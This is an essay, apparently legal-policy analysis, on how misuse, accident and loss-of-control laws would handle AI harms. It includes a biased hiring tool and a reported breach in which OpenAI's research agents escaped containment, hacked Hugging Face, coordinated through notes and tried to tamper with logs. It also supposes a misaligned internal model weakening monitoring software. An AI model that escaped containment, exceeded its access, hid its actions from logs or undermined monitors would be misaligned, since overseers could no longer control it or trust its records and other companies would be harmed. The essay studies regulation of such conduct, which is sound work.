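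| Case | Misuse law | Accident law | Loss-of-control law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a model to help build a weapon | Covered | Partly: victims can sue, but the model did what its user asked | Partly: evaluators may find the dangerous ability, if the model is large enough |
| A hiring tool discriminates | Not covered, unless the employer intends it | Covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, because no person intended the break-in | Partly: Hugging Face would have to prove fault and loss | Covered, if the models are large enough |
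| A misaligned model works only inside its developer | Not covered | Not covered until it harms someone | Covered, if the model is large enough |

### Misuse law and human intent

The misuse law works best in the weapon case. The graduate intends the harm, so prosecutors have a defendant, and the access rules may stop the project before anyone dies. But those rules depend on developers acting on what they see. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says the company still failed to suspend his access or warn the people he had named in his chats.

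An employer that unknowingly buys a biased hiring tool commits no crime under this law. The law applies even less to the misaligned internal model, because nobody is giving the model harmful instructions, and a developer that lets only its own staff use it already has very tight access controls.

The Hugging Face case is harder because breaking into a company's computers is normally a crime. Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*. Offences under the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, differ in the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

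| Offence | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Getting information from a computer without authorisation | Intentional access |
| Computer fraud | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sending it and intending the damage |
| Damaging a computer through unauthorised access | Intentional access, with recklessness about the damage |

Cohen and colleagues think the last offence could apply to a company that turns off safeguards, tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some route to the internet. They seem right that this could be reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction.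 However, Morris deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant to contain its agents.

In early August 2026, Cohen and colleagues found that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Two days later, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarised a federal appeals court as saying that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. This works when a criminal sends an agent to steal data, but it is less helpful when the "user" is a company running a test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar possible gap in the UK's 1990 computer-crime statute, because it is unclear whether releasing a harmful system through negligence or recklessness is an offence.

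One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law, as SB 53 does for crimes by unsupervised models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "fictive approach" and notes that judges and jurors may struggle with it when an agent does things that would be very hard for a human. The Hugging Face breach involved about 17,000 actions in under two days. It is hard to picture a person doing that, or to decide which of 700 cooperating agents the imaginary person should replace. The essay argues for giving AI agents legal duties of their own instead.

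### Strict liability

Paul Ohm's proposal to the Senate would apply strict liability in some cases, meaning a company pays for a harm even if it neither intended the harm nor was careless. Businesses that use explosives often face strict liability already. Arnold, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, gives the release of hazardous chemicals as a precedent. He recommends strict liability for AI developers when their systems contribute to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the weapon case, the victims could then recover money from the developer, and the graduate could still go to prison.

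Liu reports that Ohm wants strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. This might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted the hearing, because the breach injured nobody and a website that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Ohm's other proposal would be more useful here. According to LaCasse, he suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already allows victims to sue, but only over a violation, which raises the problem of intent again.

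Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act sets a standard between intent and strict liability. They introduced it around the start of October, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. OpenAI ran its test to find out how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny that it knew. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and courts have long experience with that question.

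### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The September 2026 lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) shows how difficult these cases are under existing law. In its complaint, LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to access them (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST, which was not the company the agents hacked, is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and says it has standing because the breach forced it to divert staff and money (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

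LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, to keep OpenAI from blaming the agents. Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The law rules out that defense, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

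According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's complaint says OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since one team noticed some of the agents' behaviour in May. A court would have to decide whether that team's knowledge counts as the company's, and whether knowing that agents misuse an internal server is the same as knowing that they will break into another company.

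LASST's case against OpenAI seems to be the first public one that tries to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems, according to a report Constantin cites. Because LASST wants a court order rather than damages, winning would not make OpenAI pay for the breach. The order would matter more if the agents escaped again, because a company that violates a court order can face penalties for contempt.

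### Accident law: defect, damage and money

The accident law is the only one of the three that properly covers the hiring tool, and its testing requirement matters more here than the right to sue. Testing lets the company compare groups before the tool rejects a real applicant, whereas a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the tool treats women worse. Suppose the tool approves 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The women's approval rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American employment regulators have long used as a rough warning sign.

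Once someone has been hurt, the accident law mainly offers a lawsuit, in which the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective. Tech Observer lists the claims in one suit over ChatGPT, which include strict liability for a defective design, failure to warn, and negligence. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that something was wrong with the design. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, while some ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff also claims that the company's systems are defectively designed.

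Both tests work badly for misalignment. The plaintiff would have to find out which training decision produced the behaviour, and the company holds most of the evidence. Consumers' expectations are hard to apply to the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never sold it. Product liability mainly covers products that companies put on the market, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence instead. Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

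In the weapon case, the model did what its user asked, so the developer can say that the graduate's crime caused the deaths. OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The weapon's victims could reply that a model without adequate safeguards is itself defective.

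Lawsuits also usually require damage. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and it demanded $100 million from OpenAI. But it had not sued when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and nothing was forcing OpenAI to pay. A near miss gives nobody a claim. If the misaligned internal model weakens the monitoring software but has not yet hurt anyone outside the company, the only victim is the developer.

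A company that causes a catastrophe may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. If a safeguard could remove the risk for $2 billion a year, society would benefit from it, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

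Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but only if insurers sold enough cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November against five developers, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies warn investors about many unlikely events, so this isn't an estimate of the risk, but it does suggest that insurance alone won't be enough for the largest disasters. Strict liability doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes a case easier to win but doesn't increase the defendant's ability to pay.

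### Loss-of-control law and internal deployment

The loss-of-control law fits the Hugging Face intrusion best. Monitoring might have revealed the agents' message board in May, and OpenAI would have had to report the escape. But the intrusion happened during the kind of evaluation that this law requires. A legislature that orders more tests of dangerous abilities therefore also needs rules for how companies contain those tests.

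Many AI rules apply only once a company releases or sells something. A rule tied to release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company did not intend to release it. A misaligned model can do particular damage inside the company, where it may be allowed to work on valuable code, large computing clusters and the training of later models. Customers and journalists can't see any of this, and other companies may find out only if the model breaks into their systems.

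California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring summaries of internal risks, but developers mostly have to report incidents only after harm occurs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. It later emerged that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. The state could argue that this was reportable deception if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

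Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but does not think the work is finished. An obvious amendment would require reports of escapes that injure nobody, as the federal FRONTIER Act would.

A stricter law also has to define when internal use begins. Under the model law, evaluators test a model before the developer starts using it. At OpenAI, an agent left the first known note for other agents during training, possibly before such a test would have taken place. The "embedded evaluations" that Marius Hobbhahn recommended would have had a better chance of catching the note, because independent researchers would be present throughout development. Companies can reasonably object that this gives outsiders access to their most valuable secrets. A legislature could require security clearances and penalize leaks, as governments do for inspectors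 in other sensitive industries.

The power to shut down a model is less useful without this kind of access. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that companies could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation under the AI Kill Switch Act. But Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests, and until then officials would not have known which company to call.

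### What size thresholds omit

A law that covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations leaves out a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, even if it is almost as capable as one the law covers. The gap may grow as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing power. Gavin Newsom complained in his veto of SB 1047 that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, wants laws to cover any system that crosses any one of several thresholds, including one for computing power. A model that did well on a hacking test would then be covered even if it took little computing power to train.

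The threshold also doesn't depend on how people deploy a model. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where an organisation uses a system, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. They suggest giving it only the permissions its task requires. At the water utility, an agent that controls the pumps can burst a main on its own, while one that only recommends a pressure setting can't unless a person follows its advice. The loss-of-control law treats both the same because it puts duties on the developer and none on the utility.

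This law also leaves out most everyday harm. A hiring tool may be small enough to run on an office computer, in which case the law doesn't cover it. Even if the tool uses a frontier model, the evaluators will be looking for deception and hacking, and could approve a model that consistently ranks women too low.

There is still a good case for a size threshold, because it lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on a few companies and spares small businesses from tests designed for much more capable systems. The gap it leaves becomes a serious problem only if no other law covers the smaller models and their users.

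### What all three laws miss

Some harms would remain even if legislators passed all three model laws and enforced them well. These are mostly structural risks. Hung and colleagues found that, apart from competition, few federal documents mention such risks.

Concentration of power can fall outside all three framings. Suppose a company's models are reliable and obedient, and most businesses and government offices come to depend on them. Nobody has misused a model, no product is defective, and no system has escaped. The company's executives could still decide who gets access, what it costs and which questions the models refuse to answer. A misuse law that requires customer checks could make this concentration more likely, because large companies can afford the checks more easily than smaller competitors.

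Remedies for other dangers can also conflict with efforts to limit this power. At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Hawley criticised AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, LaCasse reports. Rivals that want to agree on a slower pace of development may need such an exemption, but if it were too broad, they could also agree to keep prices high or new competitors out.

Job loss does not fit the framings either, since it may result from a system that works as intended. More testing and better alignment could increase it, because employers have more reason to replace people with a system they can trust.

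Harm can also come from the interaction of many agents. If 20 electricity companies each used an agent to buy emergency power when supplies looked tight, all the agents could respond to the same warning on a hot afternoon and buy at once, driving up the price and creating the shortage the purchases were meant to prevent. Each agent would have done what its owner wanted and would have passed its own test. Evaluators under the loss-of-control law would miss this because they examine one model at a time. The Hugging Face breach also involved many agents, but they all belonged to one company, which could have monitored them together.

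Finally, all three laws do too little about deliberate choices by developers and governments. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Carrier Management (2026). That definition would not cover a company that deliberately trains a model to favour its owner's political views. A misuse law might cover critics who break into a government's systems, but governments usually exempt their own police and intelligence services when they act with legal authority. An AI system that identifies protesters could therefore be accurate, aligned with its users and legal.

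### Does existing law already cover this?

One reply is that legislators don't need an AI law for every harm, because labour, competition, privacy and tort law already apply. In the words of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, "No law has an AI exemption". Prosecutors seem to agree. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and many of their accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The hiring tool is another example, since employment law prohibited discrimination long before companies used AI to choose staff.

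Job loss is a harder test of this reply. Suppose a company replaces 3,000 call-centre workers with AI agents that it trained on recordings of their calls.

- Labour law would generally require the company to give 60 days' notice of the layoffs in the United States, and perhaps to negotiate with a union.
- Privacy law might restrict the use of the recordings, depending on the state and on what workers and callers had agreed to.
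- Competition law would matter if a single supplier controlled the market for these agents or bought up its rivals.
- Tort law would probably not help, because finding a cheaper way to answer the phone does not wrong anyone.

Existing law covers much of how the company makes the change, but it does not prevent the loss of 3,000 jobs or fully compensate for it. It offers even less to people who would have applied for those jobs the following year. This isn't necessarily a reason for a new AI law. Someone who loses a job to software needs much the same help as someone who loses it to a factory abroad, and unemployment insurance or tax policy may be a better way to provide it. The reply is right that AI laws need not cover everything, but the present laws are not enough.

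Existing law also becomes less predictable as plaintiffs stretch it to cover AI. Liu reports that Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" about AI agents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups that sued five developers in November want a court to halt further development of the companies' AI systems. The groups are relying on California's general law against unfair business practices. Even someone who wants a halt might prefer a legislature to order it, since a single state judge has no staff to evaluate models and no authority to negotiate with other countries.

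### One law for all three framings

A law that combined the three model laws would cover all four cases in the table, apart from misaligned models below the size threshold. Most of the structural harms would remain. The combined law could also name many dangers but do little about any of them, because its regulator would have to check customers' identities, hiring statistics and evidence of deceptive models with the same budget.

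It is hard to tell from existing evidence whether broad laws have weaker enforcement. Hung and colleagues' federal count shows that documents often mention a risk without detailed measures to address it, but this is also true of risks that very few documents mention. The EU has one of the broadest AI laws and also the most complete binding rules in Schwab and colleagues' sample, which counts against the idea that breadth makes a law weak. However, the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. Breadth may therefore delay rules more than it weakens them, although one example can't establish this.

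A combined law does not need a single regulator. Prosecutors could handle deliberate crimes, employment and product regulators could handle hiring tools and other ordinary systems, and a specialist body could evaluate frontier models. This would use their existing expertise but create boundary disputes, since an incident like the Hugging Face breach could fall within the remit of any of them. The law could reduce these disputes by sending all incident reports to one office, which would share them with the others.

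Combining the laws could also make companies less willing to look for problems. Anthropic searched its old test records and found break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. If every such discovery could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise against the next search. Aviation regulators have addressed a similar problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. An AI law could do the same for developers that report an escape promptly and preserve the evidence, while keeping the full penalties for those that hide it. Victims should be able to sue in either case, because a report does not repair their systems.
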